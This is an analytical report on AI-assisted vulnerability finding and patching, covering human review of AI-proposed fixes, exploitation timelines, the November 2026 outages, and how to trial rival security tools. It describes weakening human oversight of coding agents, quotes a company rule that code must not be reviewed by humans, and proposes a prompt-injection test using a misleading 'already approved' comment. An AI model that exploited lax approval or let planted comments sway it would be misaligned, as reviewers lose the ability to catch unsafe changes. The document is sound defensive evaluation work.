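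Cloudflare's engineers write that their system has moved the bottleneck from finding bugs to reviewing and releasing fixes. Some of the delay is deliberate. They spread the patches over several releases because making 80 changes at once would probably break something. Before any change reaches production, a person must also approve a dry run, which shows what the change would do without making it.

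Just reviewing the patches is a lot of work. If an engineer spends half an hour on each patch, 80 patches take 40 hours, a full working week. At the same rate, the 7,245 findings Cloudflare had sent to its engineering teams by June would take about 90 working weeks. Half an hour is an assumption, and a patch to login code could take much longer.

Cloudflare's release times are still short compared with other companies'. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for others, using data from February 2026. *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that customers of the security-testing company Synack took an average of 38 days in 2025, down from 63 the year before. The comparison is rough because Moody's counts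 from public disclosure, while Cloudflare's engineers start with a patch already available. A customer that normally releases software once a month won't match Cloudflare's 5 days just because it gets the patch sooner.

### How carefully people review AI's work

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, is a particular risk here because a customer sees a proposal only after software and Cloudflare's staff have passed it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy, pay less attention to repeated warnings, and sometimes treat passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code is correct.

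*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to code review at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

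People reviewed 89 percent of pull requests before the increase and 68 percent at the end. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. AI tools reviewed most of the pull requests that people didn't.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the lighter review caused no obvious drop in quality. This is weak reassurance for security patches, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a patch that leaves a flaw open may work normally until someone attacks it. The study also covered only one company, with unusually generous access to AI tools.

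Anthropic tested reviewers more directly. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve many commands before running them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

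An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the requests with this check, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code. A company's engineers may be more careful with their own application, but the decline over a session is still a reason not to ask them to approve 80 patches in an afternoon.

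Some developers conclude that people should stop reviewing code altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Anthropic's results support using automation to recognise dangerous commands, but judging a patch often depends on facts that aren't in the code, such as whether support staff should be able to read every order. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

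People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of preference, but the gap suggests that it's better to ask people for a few decisions and give them enough context to judge each one.

The context in an approval request has to show what the change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any command. A firewall rule can be just as hard to judge from its text, but it is much easier to judge from a list of the traffic it would have blocked yesterday.

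### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Careful review takes time, and attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) cites data from the security company Rapid7 showing that attackers took an average of three days to exploit high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026. The data covered only 43 exploited flaws. Rapid7 (2026) had earlier found that the median time from a serious flaw's publication to its listing in the KEV catalogue fell from 8.5 to 5 days in 2025.

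Even Cloudflare's five days can be too slow. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

A patching schedule cannot prevent attacks that come before the patch. Of the 884 flaws that the security company VulnCheck newly identified as exploited in 2025, attackers had used about 29 percent on or before the day the flaw's CVE entry appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

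*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer delay, with a median of 272 days from publication to confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in the KEV catalogue. Nearly half took more than a year, so a team that misses the first week still has good reason to patch. These figures don't contradict Rapid7's for recent flaws, because the catalogue began in 2021 and includes many older flaws, and CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack.

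Most flaws are never exploited, as far as anyone can tell. Google's researchers saw attacks on 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck's count is higher, at 1,363 of about 100,000, or about 1.4 percent, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

These figures all cover publicly disclosed flaws. When Cloudflare finds a flaw in a customer's private code, no announcement alerts attackers, so the figures don't justify rushing out all 80 patches. An attacker could still find the flaw independently, so patches should go out sooner if there are signs of probing. But in open-source code, a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches into working attacks, so a company with public code should publish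 a fix only when it is ready to deploy it.

### The outages of November 2026

Hasty patching has its own dangers. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures disrupted Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the hotel company Marriott, the US National Security Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours.

The outage most clearly linked to patching was at the NSA. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to work that followed an October alert about flaws AI had helped find in PHP. Clayton said that after patching, some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said only that an internal network for classified information had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

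The causes of the other failures are less clear. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer, but didn't explain what the fix was for. It said AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford University called a common cause very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

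Several experts still suspect that the rush to patch was a major factor in the November failures. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company A Security sells automated security testing, told The Business Times that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The failures aren't proof that patching caused most of the damage, but at the NSA a security fix took down the system it was meant to protect.

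In December 2025, a hurried change to Cloudflare's React2Shell protection led to an outage. In May, Cloudflare's engineers nevertheless wrote that companies should be able to deploy a fix everywhere at once. That ability is valuable in an emergency, but it also means a company could deploy a faulty fix to all its systems before noticing the problem.

If an edge rule blocks the attack, testing the patch for a few more days can be an acceptable risk. If no rule can cover the flaw, as with a missing ownership check, the team can switch off the affected feature. An online shop, for example, can manage without spreadsheet exports for a week. If the flaw is in something the shop can't switch off, such as its login page, an urgent patch may be worth the risk, provided the team can reverse it quickly.

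### A procedure for approval and release

The customer should name its approvers before the scan, when nobody is under pressure. A reasonable division for an online shop would be:

| Change | Who signs | How it goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Edge rule with no sign of attack | The application's owner and a security engineer | Log for a day, then Block |
| Edge rule during an attack | The security engineer on call, or Cloudflare under standing permission | Block at once, with the owner reviewing it the same day |
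| Urgent patch | A developer who knows the code and a security engineer who has run the proof of concept | A small share of traffic first, then everyone |
| Other patches | A developer who knows the code | Small batches in normal releases |

Requiring two approvals helps only if the approvers check different things. The developer should confirm that the application still works correctly, and the security engineer should confirm that the fix blocks the attack.

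In a staged release, the team sends a small share of requests to the patched version and watches for errors before increasing that share. Suppose the shop receives a million requests a day and sends 1 percent of them, about 417 an hour, to the patched version. If the patch breaks one request in a thousand, the team has about a one-in-three chance of seeing a failure in the first hour. For a 95 percent chance, it needs about 3,000 requests, which takes just over seven hours. Meanwhile, visitors on the old version remain exposed, so any edge rule should stay on for everyone.

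Rolling back a patch also restores the flaw it fixed. If the shop releases 80 patches together and one breaks the checkout, rolling back restores all 80 flaws. Small batches limit this damage and make the faulty patch easier to find. The team should practise the rollback beforehand, especially if a patch changes the database, because the old code may not work with the new data. The team should also keep a record of each change for months, even if the release seemed to go well, because a defect can stay hidden, as Microsoft's did.

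**Expiry dates.** Each approval of an edge rule should expire on a fixed date. To match Cloudflare's own release times, this could be 5 days after deployment for an urgent flaw and 20 days for any other. The owner must then either renew the approval, or confirm that the patch is live and remove the rule. If the owner does neither, the rule should stay on and a manager should decide. Standing permission should expire too, perhaps every three months, so that someone regularly reviews what Cloudflare has deployed under it.

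### Signs that approval has become a formality

A log of who approved each change, when and with what comments can reveal a failing review process. Warning signs include:

- Reviewers approve long patches within a minute or two of opening them.
- The number of approvals rises while the number of comments stays the same, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.
- Approvals arrive in batches just before a deadline.
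- Reviewers can't explain what a patch changes or which attack it stops.
- Developers use the emergency procedure for ordinary fixes.
- Owners renew edge rules repeatedly without asking about the patch.

A very high approval rate can mean that automatic checks filtered out most of the bad patches, or that reviewers are missing them. Even if only 5 percent of the patches that reach a reviewer are wrong, the chance that a set of 80 contains no wrong ones is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 percent, so a reviewer who approves all 80 has almost certainly missed at least one.

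The most direct test of reviewers is to plant mistakes, as Anthropic did. Once a month, a security engineer could add a patch that fixes only one of two vulnerable routes, or an edge rule that would block a known legitimate program. The release system must keep these from going live even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers miss most of the planted mistakes, the team should give each person fewer proposals a day, even though fixes will take longer to reach production.

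## Testing the service and comparing it with rivals

By late 2026, companies could buy dozens of products that use AI agents to find software flaws or investigate security alerts. Sellers have published little evidence of how well they work, so a buyer who wants to know whether Cloudflare's service works better than a rival's needs to run a trial.

### How far agents have spread in security operations

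Cloudflare's service was one of more than 35 products and services that OpenAI's partners announced on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes what 16 of the partners do with the models. Most investigate alerts, rank risks or vet other AI agents, and Cloudflare's is the only entry that mentions proposing patches. Some of the work is unfinished, and Cisco, for example, is still validating the models in its scanners.

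CrowdStrike (2026), whose software monitors company computers for attacks, announced on 2 September that its experts would use GPT-5.6-Cyber to assess customers' risks and analyse the paths an attacker could take. The same day, it introduced groups of agents that investigate an attack across devices, user accounts, cloud services and networks at once. Customers can let these agents act fully automatically, according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout*. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, had added OpenAI's models to its security-testing service on 12 August.

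On 7 October, Cloudflare (2026) described a second use of agents in Managed Defense, which is to analyse security alerts. Ordinary software collects the evidence, the models interpret it, and Cloudflare's analysts receive a recommendation.

These announcements show what companies sell, but customers may use far less of it. OpenAI wrote in September that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but it didn't say how much they relied on it. It also committed $1 billion to defenders with small budgets. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The subsidy will account for part of any growth in use over that period.

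Companies have announced more launches than results. Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts on security alerts now match its analysts' 92 percent of the time, up from 60 percent. Without switching models, it gave the agents more context, including instructions for each type of alert, details about the employee involved, and the reasons analysts gave for closing similar cases in the past 30 days.

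Agreement with analysts is a weak measure of accuracy, though. When agreement was 60 percent, the analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries, so they reached their own verdicts. They can now close a case with a single button that also marks the AI as correct, so some of the improvement may come from analysts accepting verdicts they would once have checked. As with Elastic's bug reports, an agent that dismissed everything could also score well if most alerts were false alarms.

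The Next Web also describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen used 18 models to attack a live network. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, but with a harness it scored 80 and rivalled the leader. The Next Web says nobody had published a comparable test of defence. The result is still a good reason for buyers to compare complete services instead of the models inside them.

### Five ways to find and fix flaws

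A company that wants to check its own application has five main choices. It can use OpenAI's Codex Security or Anthropic's Claude Security, which both scan repositories and propose patches. It can hire a penetration-testing firm to attack its systems. It can also build its own harness from the security-audit skill that Cloudflare published in June, or use Cloudflare's service if invited.

The comparison draws on the companies' own descriptions: the launch post by Sanderson and colleagues, OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, Anthropic's *Claude Security*, and Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026). The last describes testing by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team.

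| Option | What it sees | What it can change | Who reviews the output | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's service | Authorised code, routes, traffic and firewall events | The models can't change anything, but Cloudflare can deploy edge rules with the customer's authorisation | Cloudflare's staff, then the customer | No customer results |
| Codex Security | Code and commit history | Nothing until a user turns a proposed patch into a pull request | The customer | A claim of fewer false positives, without a rate |
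| Claude Security | Code and Git history, across several repositories | It can create a branch containing a patch, which the customer must approve | The customer | Flaws found in Anthropic's research, and one customer's account |
| Penetration testing by Unit 42 | Applications, network assets, leaked credentials and Palo Alto Networks' security data | It attacks systems to test them and delivers a plan for fixing them | Unit 42's experts, then the customer | 36 percent of the exposures found match no known CVE |
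| In-house harness | Whatever the company gives it | Whatever the company allows | The company's own engineers | Cloudflare's totals for its own code |

Cloudflare's main advantages are its view of live traffic and its ability to block an attack before the patch ships. Rivals can partly make up for the lack of traffic data. Claude Security writes a threat model (a description of who might attack the application and how), which the customer can edit. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at Vanta, says in Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) that the tool found logic flaws Vanta's other tools had missed. The findings also matched the team's priorities once it had added its own policy about what outsiders can reach. But someone has to keep a written policy up to date, whereas Cloudflare can measure the traffic that passes through its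 network. A code scanner also can't block attacks at the network edge while a patch is being prepared.

Codex Security and Claude Security are better suited to code that changes every day. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* that OpenAI expanded the cloud version of Codex Security in September to review new commits continuously. Claude Security also rescans changes, marking a finding as fixed when a patch lands and reopening it if the flaw returns. Sanderson and colleagues describe individual investigations of authorised code and don't mention checking every commit.

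Codex Security tries to reproduce each likely flaw in a temporary container and saves the output as evidence. It keeps findings it can't reproduce but labels them unvalidated. Codex Security can test flaws in the running system if the customer sets up an environment suited to the project, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. A first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large repository.

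There is little evidence of how well either product works. Anthropic cites more than 500 previously unknown flaws that its researchers found in open-source software, and says Claude Security uses the same model capabilities. That number shows what experts can achieve with the models, but not how many false reports they had to discard or what a customer would find. Li and colleagues' independent results for Codex and Claude Code are for general coding agents, so they don't measure the performance of either product.

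A penetration test covers problems that aren't in the code, such as a leaked password or a forgotten server. Palo Alto Networks says many of its findings without a CVE number involve several gaps that its testers had to find and combine. But its 36 percent figure doesn't measure skill, because a misconfigured server wouldn't normally have a CVE number no matter who found it. CrowdStrike's platform adds data from employees' devices, which helps detect a compromised laptop but won't reveal a missing ownership check in an online shop.

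An in-house harness gives the company the most control over its code and its choice of model, but it takes up its engineers' time. The published skill is a modest starting point. It runs seven phases in one session, and at the end a fresh agent checks every finding against the source again. It is also a useful comparison in a trial, because a company can run it without buying a new service.

Cloudflare's service looks the most promising for a site that already uses Cloudflare and releases software once a month, because an edge rule can protect the site during the long wait for a patch. A company that releases several times a day gains less from that rule and should probably start with a continuous scanner. A company can also combine these tools. OpenAI presents Codex Security as an addition to conventional scanners, which still give broad and predictable coverage.

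### Designing a trial

A trial needs code whose flaws the buyer already knows. For the online shop, it could work like this:

1. Copy the application to a private test site without real customer data, and plant 20 flaws in it. Choose types that the shop could plausibly have, such as missing ownership checks, SQL injection and method override bypasses.
2. Include 20 pieces of code that once had similar flaws and now have correct fixes. These are the control. A tool that flags them is reacting to code that looks risky without checking whether it is.
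3. Run Cloudflare's service, a conventional scanner such as CodeQL, and a model from another company on the same code. Run each three times, because results vary between runs.
4. Rewrite the findings in one format, remove the tools' names, and give them to engineers who didn't plant the flaws. They should try to reproduce every finding, including those that match no planted flaw, because some of these may be real.
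5. Test every patch with attacks and legitimate requests that the tools have never seen.
6. Run each proposed edge rule on the real site in Log mode for a week, and count the legitimate requests it would have blocked. This works even though the real site doesn't have the planted flaw, provided its routes are the same.
7. Record the bill and everyone's hours, including the time spent on setting up, removing duplicates and rejecting false positives.

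The buyer should define what counts as a "find" before starting. A report that names the right function but the wrong cause shouldn't count, because it could lead to a wrong patch. A find that appears in all three runs should count once, although it's worth recording how many runs it appeared in.

Unlike the code scanners, Cloudflare's service uses live traffic to guide its search and rank its findings, and a private test site has none. The team could send scripted traffic through Cloudflare to the test site, making some routes busy, some quiet and some the target of simulated attacks. They could then plant a flaw on a quiet route to see whether the hunters neglect code that gets little traffic. Scripted traffic only imitates real traffic, so the team should judge the ranking separately on findings from the real application.

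The repository's history can reveal the planted flaws. Claude Security can read Git history and Codex Security reviews past commits, so either may detect a recent change that removes an ownership check. Deleting the history would prevent this, but it would also remove information the tools normally use. Spreading the planted flaws among ordinary-looking commits is fairer.

Some products also hide some of their results. GitHub suppresses findings from its AI scan that duplicate CodeQL alerts, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). This is convenient in daily use, but in a trial it would make the AI scan appear to have missed every flaw that CodeQL found. The team should run the two scans separately or count the suppressed findings.

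Checking that the application still works isn't enough to judge the patches. The security company Veracode tested code written by 18 models and found that it nearly always worked, but 38 percent of it was vulnerable, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. Even the two best models failed more than a quarter of the security tasks. The models were writing new code rather than repairing existing code, but a patch is also new code and can work while still being vulnerable.

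The trial can also test prompt injection. One planted flaw could sit beneath a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the function. If, over several runs, a tool consistently misses the flaw when the comment is present and finds it when the comment is removed, the comment probably influenced the tool.

### What a result of 14 out of 20 means

Suppose Cloudflare's service finds 14 of the 20 planted flaws, or 70 percent. Its success rate on similar flaws could be a good deal higher or lower, because 20 is a small sample. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

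(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the share of planted flaws found (0.70), n is the number planted (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is (0.796 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 48 to 85 percent.

Suppose a rival finds 11 of the same 20 flaws, or 55 percent. Its interval runs from about 34 to 74 percent, which overlaps heavily with Cloudflare's. Because both tools searched the same code, the team can compare them more precisely by counting only the flaws that one found and the other missed. If both found 9, Cloudflare's service alone found 5 and the rival alone found 2, the comparison depends on 7 flaws. Two equally good tools would split 7 flaws at least that unevenly about 45 percent of the time, so the trial gives almost no reason to prefer either.

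The team would need about 120 planted flaws to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, assuming the tools disagreed at the same rate. Repeating the trial on the same 20 flaws shows how consistent each tool is, but it doesn't help much in detecting a difference between them because it adds no new flaws.

Professional testers also have trouble comparing rival models. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level security tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that the difference was within the margin of error. In a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, which is too close to show which model is better.

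A small trial can still show a large difference. If the conventional scanner found only 3 of the 20 flaws, its interval would be about 5 to 36 percent, well below the interval for a tool that found 14. When two tools are close, the buyer should compare them on something a small trial can measure better, such as staff hours, or on terms that need no trial, such as how long each company keeps the code.

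### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make every tool look better than it is.

Someone who plants a flaw usually puts a textbook example in a single function, where the changed lines may not match the style of the surrounding code. Real flaws have often survived years of review and testing, so the obvious ones are already gone. Many also depend on several parts of the program. For instance, password guesses may go unlimited because one developer assumes that the login page limits them and another assumes that the firewall does.

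The choice of flaws can also favour the models. In Veracode's test, the models improved most at avoiding cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. Veracode considers it the easiest flaw to fix by recognising a pattern. The models improved little on flaws that required following data through several functions. If finding flaws is similar to avoiding them, a trial of mostly simple scripting flaws would overstate how well a tool finds flaws in a real application.

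The best source of realistic flaws is the company's own history of security fixes. Engineers can undo old fixes in the test copy, which restores mistakes that developers made and reviewers missed. If the code and the fixes were never public, the models are also unlikely to have seen them in training. These flaws may still be relatively easy to find, because somebody has already found them.

The company can avoid this problem by storing each tool's findings and checking six months later which tools had found the flaws that customers, penetration testers or attackers have since discovered. There may be only a handful of these flaws, but nobody will have chosen them to suit a trial.

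### Measures that mislead

Sellers tend to publish the numbers that their systems produce automatically, but most of these can rise without the application becoming any safer.

| Common measure | How it can mislead | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | It includes duplicates and false positives | Distinct flaws that engineers have reproduced |
| Unconfirmed findings sent to engineers, where fewer is better | A tool can improve it by rejecting real flaws | Real flaws in a random sample of rejected findings |
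| Patches proposed | It includes wrong patches | Correct patches running in production |
| Attacks blocked | One automated scanner can add millions | The share of test attacks blocked, and the number of legitimate requests blocked |
| Agreement with reviewers | Reviewers may copy the tool's verdict | Agreement when reviewers decide before seeing the verdict |
| Time to a proposed patch | It leaves out review and release | Time until the correct fix is in production |

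As an example of the first measure, GitHub detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities between January and October 2026, according to its internal data. The total reflects the enormous amount of code GitHub scans, but it doesn't measure how many of the flaws were real or how many of them developers fixed.

Cloudflare chose a better target for its internal harness, which is to let as few unconfirmed findings as possible reach people. This protects engineers' time, provided that someone also checks the rejected findings for real flaws. Cloudflare also lists engineering hours saved among its main measures, but the figures it gives are processing times, such as five minutes per patch. To calculate the hours saved, it would have to compare those times with how long its engineers would have taken without the system.

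Cloudflare's React2Shell totals showed that the number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how well a rule works. It would be more informative to send 50 variations of the attack to a test site and count how many the rule stops.

For a buyer, the most useful single figure is probably the total cost per correct fix in production. In an invented example, one tool costs $4,000 and takes 60 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, while another costs $500 but takes 150 hours because it reports more false positives. If each leads to 8 correct fixes, the first costs $1,250 per fix and the second about $1,940. Staff time can easily outweigh the price of the tool. A customer of Cloudflare's service would have to ask for a quote to make this calculation. The figure should never be used alone, because it could be low for a tool that fixes 8 trivial flaws but misses the one that exposes every shopper's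 orders.
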